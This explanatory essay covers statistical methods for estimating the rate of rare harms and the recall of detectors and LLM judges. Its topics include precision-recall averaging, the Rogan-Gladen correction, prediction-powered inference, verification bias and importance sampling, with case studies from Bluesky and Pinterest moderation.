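Van Calster and colleagues object to judging medical models within fixed limits on sensitivity or specificity. They argue that requiring a test to find at least 90% of cancers could imply very different thresholds for treating patients, depending on the prevalence and the test's specificity. Their objection is strong when the limit is arbitrary, but weaker when the limit comes from the number of messages that reviewers can read. They acknowledge that limited resources can affect the right threshold.

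Measuring recall at a very low false positive rate takes many harmless examples. With 10,000 of them, a limit of 0.1% allows only ten false alarms, so a few unusual messages can move the threshold and change the measured recall.

### One detector, several average precisions

Even on the same data, average precision can depend on the software. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, tested ten popular packages on a classifier that identified a type of immune cell. The packages gave six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of 13 teams came first, tenth or last depending on the package and its settings. Most packages gave identical values for AUROC.

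The main cause is how packages fill the gaps between points on the precision-recall curve. Some join the points with straight lines, which is correct for a ROC curve but usually overstates the area under a precision-recall curve. Davis and Goadrich give an extreme example with 433 true cases and 56,164 negatives. The detector finds 2% of the true cases with no false alarms and cannot rank the remaining items. To reach a recall of about 50%, it would have to flag roughly half of everything, and its precision would be below 1%. A straight line puts precision at that recall at about 50%, and the area under the line is 0.50, while the correct area is 0.031.

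Large gaps occur when many items have the same score, which is common with language-model judges. A judge that rates messages from 1 to 5 gives at most five points on the curve, and a yes-or-no judge gives only one besides the end of the curve. For a yes-or-no judge with 80% recall and 17% precision at a base rate of 0.1%, average precision is 0.13 when calculated in steps, as in the ten-message example. Some packages instead start the curve at 100% precision and draw straight lines between points, which gives 0.48. Nearly all of that difference comes from thresholds the judge does not have, so its precision and recall are more informative than either average.

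Chen and colleagues advise against joining points on the curve with straight lines, and ask researchers to state the package, its version and the method it uses. The choice of method also affects results for judges that give graded scores. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and ranked sessions by the number of steps it flagged. Many sessions tied, so they warn that the resulting AUROC and average precision are coarse.

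## How can the rate of a rare harm be estimated with an imperfect judge?

The simplest estimate of how common a harm is, the share of items a judge flags, can be far too high even when the judge is good. If a judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the true base rate is 0.1%, then its flag rate is

0.1% × 90% + 99.9% × 1% = 1.09%

This is eleven times the true rate. Running the judge on more messages would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the overestimate.

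False alarms push the flag rate up and missed cases pull it down. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two cancel at only one base rate, which is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate. For this judge it is 1 / (1 + 10), or 9.1%. The flag rate is too high when the base rate is below that and too low when it is above. Estimates of rare harms therefore tend to be too high, unless missed cases outnumber false alarms.

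### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can undo the bias. The flag rate equals the false positive rate plus π × (recall − false positive rate), and solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) is 0.1%, the true base rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening test results.

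The correction is exact when the judge's error rates are known exactly. The next table keeps the flag rate at 1.089% and varies the error rates the analyst assumes for the judge.

| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed recall | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 90% | 0.100% |
| 0.9% | 90% | 0.212% |
| 1.1% | 90% | −0.012% |
| 1.0% | 80% | 0.113% |
| 1.0% | 45% | 0.202% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate doubles the estimate or makes it negative, because the formula subtracts 1% from 1.089% and the error is larger than the difference. Recall would have to be wrong by a factor of two to change the estimate as much. At a base rate of 0.1%, a one-point error in the false positive rate shifts the estimate about 999 times as much as a one-point error in recall. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives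 the same ratio, (1 − π) / π, where π is the base rate, for a different estimation method.

Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 points takes about 38,000 labelled harmless messages. The flag rate on ordinary traffic can't be used as the false positive rate, because the formula would then always estimate the rate of harm as zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Correcting for these error rates changes a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% and a raw rate of 8% to 5.7%, but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged, because at that rate the judge's false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. The study's main conclusions were the same with and without the correction.

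*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction in an audit of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For a film dataset, the study had only three human labels to estimate the judge's specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.

An analyst who can't measure the false positive rate well enough can still set an upper limit on π. True flags are only part of all flags, so π cannot exceed the flag rate divided by recall. In the example this limit is 1.21%, which is valid but far above the true rate. The limit gets closer to the true rate as the judge raises fewer false alarms.

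### Intervals and the division of labels

In practice, people estimate recall and the false positive rate from a calibration set, a collection of items that both humans and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this set as well as from the traffic. If the judge labels *n* items, and the calibration set contains *m₁* true cases and *m₀* harmless items, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

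[flag rate · (1 − flag rate) / n + (1 − π)² · FPR · (1 − FPR) / m₀ + π² · recall · (1 − recall) / m₁] / (recall − FPR)²

where FPR is the false positive rate. The first term shrinks as the judge reads more traffic, which is cheap. The other two shrink only with more human labels. Before computing the interval, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to each of the two calibration counts. Without this adjustment, a judge that flagged none of 100 harmless items would appear to have a false positive rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty at all.

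Suppose the judge in the example reads a million messages, and the calibration set has 1,000 true cases and 1,000 harmless messages. The formula, without the small adjustments, gives an interval of 0.1% ± 0.69 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8%. Uncertainty about the false positive rate accounts for 99.9% of the variance, and knowing the judge's recall perfectly would not visibly narrow the interval.

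It follows that most of the labels should go to harmless items. Lee and colleagues first label a small pilot set, for example ten items of each kind, to get rough error rates. They then divide the remaining budget so that

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1 / flag rate − 1) × √(false positive rate / miss rate)

For the example judge the ratio is about 29 harmless items for each true case. The same 2,000 labels, divided this way, narrow the interval to ± 0.50 points. (The rule uses the raw flag rate in place of the base rate, which is a poor substitute here. The ideal ratio is about 330 to one, but it would narrow the interval by only another 1.5%.)

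An interval of ± 0.50 percentage points around 0.1% is still of little use, and human labelling alone would do better. If people labelled 2,000 randomly chosen messages, they would expect to find two true cases, and the margin would be roughly ± 0.14 points. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the corrected judge estimate is more precise than this human-only estimate, assuming unlimited judged items and the same number of human labels. At a base rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, the judge's false positive rate must be below about 0.07%. The example judge's rate is 1%, which gives the corrected estimate nearly 13 times the variance of the human-only estimate.

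They also checked real judges on Chatbot Arena, a platform where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven judges met the condition there, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks measure how often one answer is preferred to another, which can be near 50% of the time. A judge has the best chance of beating human labels at rates near 50%, so one that meets the condition on these benchmarks may be far from meeting it for a rare harm.

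The intervals appear trustworthy at moderate rates. In 10,000 simulated repetitions at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%, they contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw flag rate almost never did, except near the point where the judge's errors cancel out. The simulations did not test any rate between 0% and 5%.

The calibration set can have a different base rate from the traffic, because the formula uses only the judge's behaviour on true cases and on harmless items, each taken separately. This matters a great deal for rare harms, since a team can collect true cases wherever it finds them. The harmless items must still be representative of real traffic, because the formula needs the judge's false positive rate on that traffic.

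### Prediction-powered inference

A rival method avoids estimating recall and the false positive rate. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's flag rate on all the traffic and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstates the rate on a random, human-labelled sample:

estimate = flag rate on all traffic − (flag rate in the sample − true rate in the sample)

If people label 10,000 of the million messages, they should find about 10 true cases, while the judge flags about 109 of the same messages. The judge therefore overstates the rate by 0.99 percentage points, and subtracting this from its estimate of 1.09% gives a corrected rate of 0.1%.

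A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that controls how much influence the judge has:

estimate = true rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on all traffic − flag rate in the sample)

With λ = 1, the estimator is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's outputs. PPI++ sets λ to minimize the estimator's variance.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods mathematically for calibration items drawn at random from the traffic. They proved that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also proved that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. Their formulas give the following standard errors for a base rate of 0.1%, a recall of 90%, 10,000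 random human labels and unlimited judged traffic.

| Method | Judge with 1% false positives | Judge with 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.112 points | 0.015 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.100 points | 0.014 points |
| Human labels only | 0.032 points | 0.032 points |
| PPI++ | 0.030 points | 0.014 points |

With the first judge, ordinary prediction-powered inference is three times less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.08, so it hardly uses the judge. Having this judge label unlimited traffic then improves precision about as much as collecting 8% more human labels. With the second judge, the improvement is the same as from having five times as many human labels.

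The two judges differ in how strongly their flags correlate with the true labels. According to Shen and colleagues' formula, when judged items are plentiful, the judge reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of this correlation. For yes-or-no labels, the correlation is the Matthews correlation coefficient, calculated at the real base rate. Its square is 0.07 for the first judge and 0.81 for the second.

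These figures come from large-sample theory, but ten true cases are too few to count as a large sample, even among 10,000 messages. PPI++ also has to estimate λ from those ten cases. Chen and colleagues tested their methods in simulations with base rates from 10% to 90% and judges whose sensitivity and specificity were between 60% and 80%, so their results provide no direct evidence about harms with a base rate of 0.1%.

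One comparison on real preferences from Chatbot Arena used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the human votes as the calibration set. The 90% intervals from PPI++ had average widths of 27 to 30 points. Those from Rogan-Gladen averaged 76 to 96 points, which excludes almost none of the possible values. Both judges predicted human votes poorly, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect.

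Shen and colleagues propose a third approach. They estimate the base rate, recall and false positive rate together, but allow the two error rates to vary only within a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a small bias but reduces random error. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, it reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A version that handled items separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

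Prediction-powered inference has a weakness where the Rogan-Gladen correction is strong. Its human-labelled sample must have the same base rate as the traffic. Suppose a team uses a calibration set that is half harmful. The example judge flags 45.5% of it, which understates the true rate by 4.5 points, and adding those 4.5 points to the flag rate of 1.09% gives an estimate of 5.6%, 56 times too high. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 0.1%. (A team can also label more of the flagged messages than of the unflagged ones and adjust for it, as long as it knows each message's chance of selection.)

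### One calibration set for several models

Calibrating a judge once and reusing the result for every new model saves a lot of labelling, but it is safe only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's output. The Rogan-Gladen correction tolerates a change in base rate, but not a change in these error rates.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct one. The quantity to estimate was the difference in accuracy between the two models. On the biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

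| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared calibration made a wrong estimate much worse, still with high confidence. The judge recognized 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. When two models share a calibration set, the correction subtracts the same false positive rate from both scores, which doesn't change the difference between them. It then divides that difference by recall minus the false positive rate. That divisor was about 0.38 for Qwen, so the correction increased a misleading difference of 12.7 points to 33.

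Switching to PPI++ while still sharing the calibration set would not help. Fiedler proves that PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction once λ is chosen to remove the bias. With separate calibration, PPI++ did get the direction of the lead right, but it estimated the lead at three times its true size. Its interval excluded the true value, even when Fiedler doubled the number of human labels.

Fiedler recommends checking how much recall minus the false positive rate differs between models before sharing a calibration set. This check is too weak for rare harms. Suppose two chatbots both cause harm in 0.1% of conversations. The judge has a recall of 90% on both, but its false positive rate is 1.0% on the first and 1.1% on the second, perhaps because the second discusses sensitive subjects more often. Recall minus the false positive rate is then 0.890 for the first and 0.889 for the second,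 so the judge seems to perform almost equally well on both. But correcting the second chatbot's rate with the first's calibration gives 0.21%, which makes the second appear twice as harmful as the first. The false positive rates therefore need to be compared separately. Fiedler also advises reporting the judge's recall and specificity with intervals, which would reveal the problem if the intervals were narrow enough.

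### A judge that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed chatbot that takes food and drink orders, tested on simulated conversations for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated check meant to catch faulty behaviour, such as placing an order the customer had not confirmed, was run on each conversation. Human reviewers read the same conversations.

In one batch, the automated check caught two of the nine recurring problems the reviewers identified, a recall of 22% (interval 6% to 55%). Recall was about 18% across several pooled batches. In another batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects and the check flagged nothing.

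When the flag rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is minus the false positive rate, so the corrected estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flag rate of zero sets no limit on the true rate without independent human data. If human labels had shown that the check caught 20% of faulty conversations, zero flags in 100 would suggest a true rate below roughly 15%. But the check's measured recall for the defects in this batch was zero, and the limit can't be calculated because that requires dividing by recall.

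The language model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the model filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because the scoring form had no suitable category. Neither the notes nor the scores affected the pass-or-fail decision, which depended only on whether the chatbot crashed, failed to reply or broke a fixed rule. The low recall therefore describes the whole system, not the model alone, and better categories connected to the final decision might raise it without a better model.

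When such a check does flag something, the correction can be large. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a flag rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%, given a recall of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%. They present this only as an illustration. They had not measured the specificity, and their recall figure is based on recurring problems, whereas the formula uses the share of faulty conversations that the check flags. The test conversations also contained more difficult situations than real orders would.

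When a harm is rare, a lack of flags is even weaker evidence that the harm is absent. If 0.1% of messages contain the harm, a judge with 20% recall and no false alarms would flag, on average, one message in 5,000, so it would probably flag nothing in a test of 1,000 messages.

### Should balanced accuracy decide which judge to use?

A team choosing among several judges needs a score to compare them. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scores, including F1, select the wrong judges for estimating and comparing rates. It recommends Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, or balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so the two always rank judges in the same order.

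Their main argument is short. If two models differ in their true rates by some amount, and the judge has the same error rates on both, the flag rates differ by

J × true difference

A judge with a J of 0.9 preserves 90% of the difference, and one with a J of 0.3 preserves only 30%. Unlike F1, J stays the same when the share of true cases in the test set changes. J is also the same whether the team calls "harmful" or "harmless" the positive class.

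The argument leaves out noise. A judge that raises many false alarms has a flag rate that varies more from sample to sample, and this can swamp the difference that J preserves. When both error rates are known, the number of items needed for a given standard error is proportional to

flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / J²

For example, one judge might have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, giving a J of 0.80, while another has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, giving a J of 0.699. The first has the higher balanced accuracy. The next table shows how many items each judge must label for the standard error to be one fifth of the base rate.

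| Base rate | Judge with J = 0.80 | Judge with J = 0.699 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39 | 47 |
| 10% | 577 | 337 |
| 1% | 37,600 | 4,060 |
| 0.1% | 3,540,000 | 86,800 |

The first judge is slightly better when half of the items are harmful, but at a base rate of 0.1% it needs about 40 times as many items as the second. If the team also has to estimate the false positive rate, the second judge's advantage grows, because the first needs about 70 times as many labelled harmless items for the same precision.

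Collot and colleagues' examples don't clearly support their advice either. In one, 20% of the items are true cases. Judge A has a recall of 25% and a specificity of 97.5%, while judge B has a recall of 20% and makes no false alarms. Collot and colleagues call A better because its J is 0.225 and B's is 0.20, but B needs 25% fewer items for the same sampling error. In the other example, with a base rate of 8.3%, one judge has the higher F1 and the other has the higher balanced accuracy, but the two need almost the same number of items. At a base rate of 0.1%, the judge with the higher F1 would need 12% fewer.

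Collot and colleagues support their recommendation with 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, each used to rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But the models' true rates ranged from 1% to 50%, and the judges' false positive rates were drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%. Few of the simulated judges could have had the very low false positive rates that a rare harm requires. A further test includes a "very rare" condition, with base rates from 0.5% to 5%, but the harm is rarer only in the labelled set used to choose the judge, not in the models being ranked.

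The paper does not address sampling error at very low base rates, though its limitations section comes close. It says that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may also have a higher false positive rate, which matters in some applications, and that methods for correcting bias save many labels only when the judge correlates highly with the truth. For rare harms, that correlation is a better guide than balanced accuracy, because its square, calculated at the expected base rate, ranks judges exactly by the number of items they need.

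The same problem affects the choice of threshold. Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold that maximizes J. For the invented detector of suicidal intent, with a base rate of 0.1%, that is the low threshold, which has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1.5%. The high threshold finds only half of the cases but raises almost no false alarms, so it would need only a fifth as many messages to estimate the rate equally well. In *Minimizing Uncertainty in Prevalence Estimates*, Patrone and Kearsley (2022) choose which medical test results to count as positive by minimizing the variance of the estimated prevalence. A service that uses flags to find people at risk may still need the low threshold for that purpose, but it can use a different one to estimate the rate.

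Collot and colleagues are right that F1 changes with the base rate of the test set, and replacing it with J removes this dependence. But a judge's usefulness for counting rare harms depends on the base rate, so choosing a judge by J can select the wrong one.

### When uncorrected rates are enough

Comparing two rates requires knowing less about the judge than estimating either rate does. If the judge's error rates are the same in both settings, a higher flag rate means a higher true rate, apart from sampling error, even if those error rates are unknown. Dividing the difference in flag rates by J gives the true difference in percentage points.

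The flag rate can greatly understate a proportional change in harm. If harm doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the example judge's flag rate rises from 1.09% to 1.18%, an 8% increase. A company that accurately reported this 8% rise in flags would badly mislead readers about the harm. It would also need about 220,000 messages from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level.

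The condition that error rates stay the same is hard to meet. A rise in the false positive rate from 1.00% to 1.09% would look exactly like the doubling. Using the same judge, prompt and threshold throughout rules out some causes of such a rise, such as an update to the judge, but not changes in what people write about or in how the monitored model phrases its answers. The same problem arises when comparing how often two parties appeal to humility, if one party more often writes sentences that only resemble such appeals. Collot and colleagues warn that language-model judges may also favour output from themselves or related models, which would distort comparisons regardless of the score used to choose the judge.

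An uncorrected comparison is therefore most convincing when the difference in flag rates is much larger than any plausible change in the false positive rate. If the judge's false positive rate is known to be between 0.8% and 1.3% on two versions of a chatbot, a rise in the flag rate from 1.1% to 3% would be hard to attribute to false alarms, but a change in the false positive rate alone could explain a rise from 1.09% to 1.18%.

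A correct comparison between two models is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. On Fiedler's questions about law, Mistral Large's uncorrected judgments put Gemma 2.5 points ahead of Qwen, close to the true lead of 2.6. But the judge had overestimated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, and the errors happened to cancel. On the mathematics questions, where the models were practically tied, the same judge put Gemma 4.6 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

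## How can missed cases be counted when nearly everything is negative?

Recall is hard to measure because missed cases are among the items a detector did not flag, and almost all of those are harmless. Measuring precision takes much less labelling. If 17% of a detector's flags are correct, reading 100 of them gives its precision to within about seven percentage points. Measuring recall requires true cases found without the detector's help. At a base rate of 0.1%, labelling 10,000 random messages yields only about ten such cases.

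### Intervals for small counts

If the detector flagged eight of those ten cases, its estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the approximate variance of such an estimate as

recall × (1 − recall) / (N × π)

where N is the number of random items labelled. The matching formula for accuracy has no π in it, so rarity does not make accuracy more expensive to measure. Measuring a recall of 80% to within ten points takes about 61 true cases. That means labelling about 61,000 random messages at a base rate of 0.1%, and 610,000 at 0.01%.

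The usual interval, built from this variance, fails when counts are small. Suppose a detector finds three of the 31 humility sentences in the ValueEval'24 test set. Its estimated recall is 9.7%, and the usual interval runs from −0.7% to 20%, although recall can't be negative. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this. Its lower limit is the recall at which the probability of three or more hits is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the recall at which the probability of three or fewer hits is 2.5%. In this example, it runs from 2% to 26%.

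If none of *n* random items is a true case, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and it works because the probability of drawing no cases, (1 − rate)ⁿ, falls to 5% when *n* × rate is about 3. A team that reads 1,000 random messages and finds no suicidal intent has therefore shown only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which is three times the base rate in the example.

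The rule also applies to misses. A detector that finds all 31 humility sentences could still miss up to about 10% of such sentences in general. Showing that a detector misses no more than 1% of true cases takes 300 true cases with no misses. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding that many cases takes about 300,000 random messages.

### Verification bias

Random samples require so much reviewing that many teams check only what the detector flagged, perhaps with a few other items. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. In the earlier example, the detector had eight hits, two misses and 40 false alarms in 10,000 messages. If reviewers read every flagged message and 1% of the rest, they will see all eight hits but, on average, only 0.02 misses. Recall will appear to be almost 100% instead of 80%. The false positive rate will appear to be 29% instead of 0.4%, because the reviewers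 see every false alarm but only about 1% of the messages that the detector correctly passed.

The bias is common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

Correcting the bias is simple if the team knows what share of each group it checked. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented cancer study with 500 patients:

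| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50 × 100/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 5 × 400/40 = 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. After correcting for patients who did not have a biopsy, the sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

The correction is right on average but very unstable. Each cancer found after a normal scan counts as ten, so the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the biopsies had found two such cancers, 87% if they had found one and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a study of 5,000 people in which only 10% had the definitive test. Its corrected AUROC was about as uncertain as that of a study of 100 people who all had the test.

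The correction also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. That assumption would fail for a chatbot whose developer learned of missed cases mainly from user complaints, because users are more likely to complain about some harms than others.

### Two samples from Bluesky

The social network Bluesky publishes the labels that its moderation service puts on posts. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used these labels to measure the service's precision and recall in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. They read 1,000 posts from 2025 that the service had labelled as harmful and judged 83.7% of them unsafe, which is the service's precision. They also read 1,000 random posts from the full stream and judged 27 unsafe. The service had labelled only six of those, a recall of 22.2%. Checking only labelled posts would not have revealed the 21 it missed.

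The exact interval for six out of 27 is 9% to 42%, so recall is low but imprecisely measured. The service caught six of the ten unsafe posts in categories it labels automatically, mainly sexual and graphic images. It caught none of the other 17, which belong to categories that human moderators handle, such as rudeness and threats. By the rule of three, recall for those 17 could be as high as 18%. Moderators mostly see posts that someone has reported, so a low figure is plausible.

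The precision of 0.837 also needs adjusting, because Singh and colleagues sampled about 111 posts for each of nine labels, but the service uses some labels far more than others. It applied "porn" to 7.4 million posts, and all 111 in the sample were unsafe. It applied "rude" to 220,000, and the researchers agreed with about half of the sampled ones. Weighting each label by how often the service used it raises precision to about 0.95.

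The researchers also searched directly for missed posts by finding the unlabelled posts most similar to 336 labelled image posts. They judged 36 of the unlabelled posts unsafe. The image classifier had scored 22 of these below a threshold, and no rule covered the content of the other 14. These findings are useful for repairing the system, but they don't give an estimate of recall, because nobody knows what share of all missed posts resemble a labelled one.

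### Sampling by risk score

A team can sample more heavily where misses are likely and still get an unbiased estimate of the number of misses. It gives each item a known chance of selection, higher for items with higher risk scores, and then weights each labelled item by the inverse of that chance.

Suppose a million messages include 1,000 true cases, and the detector flags 800 of them. The team divides the messages into three groups and can label 10,000 messages in total.

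| Group | Messages | Chance of selection | Labelled | True cases found | Weight | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 1 in 4 | 1,000 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Not flagged, medium score | 96,000 | 1 in 24 | 4,000 | 6 | 24 | 144 |
| Not flagged, low score | 900,000 | 1 in 180 | 5,000 | 0 | 180 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 800/944, or 85%. The weights work because a message with a 1 in 24 chance of selection appears, on average, in one sample out of 24, and counts 24 times when it does.

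The true recall is 80%, because the low-score group contains 56 true cases. A sample of 5,000 will contain none of them about 73% of the time. If it includes one, that case counts as 180 and the estimated recall drops to 71%. If it includes two, the estimate is 61%. A single mistaken label in this group would distort the estimate just as much, so it is worth having several people check any case labeled true that has a large weight.

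Finding no cases in the sample from the low-score group can be just as misleading, because the usual formulas then count no uncertainty from that group. By the rule of three, the group could still contain up to 540 true cases, which would put recall as low as 54%. Not sampling the group at all would be worse, because the recall estimate would then be close to 85% every time, with a narrow interval and no way to discover the error.

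The standard error of this estimate is about 9 points, compared with 13 for 10,000 random labels, so the weighted sample is about as precise as 18,000 random labels. Roughly three quarters of the variance comes from the low-score group. If all 200 missed cases had medium scores, the same design would be about as precise as 53,000 random labels. The number of labels saved therefore depends on whether the detector scores its missed cases higher than ordinary messages.

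### Pinterest's daily estimate

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking items some chance. A language model labels the sample, and the system then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Because a language model does the labeling, its false positive rate also needs monitoring.

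The risk score affects only which items the system samples, never how it labels them, so an outdated score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a simulation with badly degraded scores, the interval was 63% wider and the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

Using the risk score put 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations into the sample in three policy areas as sampling by views alone did. These ratios don't measure how many fewer labels Pinterest needs. Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, but Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the rules. With 10,000 labels, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval 46% narrower. Without the score, an interval that narrow would take about 3.4 times as many labels.

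Favouring high scores too strongly makes estimates less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few items with tiny chances of selection, and therefore very large weights, dominated every estimate. The sample was about as informative as an equally weighted sample 1% of its size. They recommend favouring high scores only as much as is needed to find enough violations.

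With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5.0% to 6.5% in the rate from one week to the next. It could also use the same sample to estimate an enforcement model's recall, because the sample includes content that the model let through and each item's chance of selection is known.

### Choosing the next items to label

The best chance of selection depends on the metric. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, give a general formula for F-scores. For recall, it makes an item's chance of selection proportional to

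√*p* × recall, if the detector did not flag the item

√*p* × (1 − recall), if it did

where *p* is the probability that the item is a true case. At a recall of 80%, an unflagged item should therefore have four times the chance of a flagged item with the same *p*. In the example with three groups, about 400 labels would go to the flagged messages, 3,300 to the medium-score group and 6,300 to the low-score group.

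The formula requires recall and *p*, which the labels are needed to estimate. Adaptive importance sampling avoids this problem by working in batches. Marchant and Rubinstein's version chooses the first batch using the detector's scores as rough estimates of *p*. After people label a batch, the method updates its estimates of *p* and the metric, recalculates the chances of selection and draws the next batch. Each label keeps a weight based on its chance of selection when the method drew it. The method works for metrics including recall, F1 and whole precision-recall curves.

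Marchant and Rubinstein tested adaptive sampling on seven datasets, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. In one, the task was to find matching product listings among 53,753 pairs, about one in 1,000 of which matched. Random sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of adaptive sampling for F1, so it would need roughly ten times as many labels to be as accurate. With 5,000 labels, precision-recall curves from random samples varied so much that they were useless, while those from adaptive sampling stayed close to the true curve. Random sampling was competitive on a dataset of tweets divided about equally between two classes.

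Poms and colleagues report similar reductions in labeling for image categories that make up about 0.1% of a dataset. Their method needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods to estimate F1 equally accurately. They also calculated that F1 scores measured on 50,000 random images have a standard deviation of about 0.055, because a sample that size contains only about 50 images from each category.

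Poms and colleagues get part of their saving by sampling at first only from the highest-scoring images, up to a few times as many as the detector flagged, and widening this range with each batch. They acknowledge that this can undercount misses, but found that the reduction in random error far outweighed the bias. The shortcut would be dangerous for rare harms. A detector of suicidal intent, for example, may give very low scores to indirect or unfamiliar wording, and the shortcut would leave those cases out.

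A simpler method chooses all the items to label at once. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026), the sampler divides the items into groups, for example by predicted class, and gives each group labels in proportion to its size. Within each group, it is more likely to pick items that the classifier probably got wrong. The next table shows how many times as many labels random sampling would need as this method to reach the same mean squared error.

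| Data | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Groups only | Scores only | Groups and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company dataset | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits (a smaller set) | 3.78% | 80 | not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

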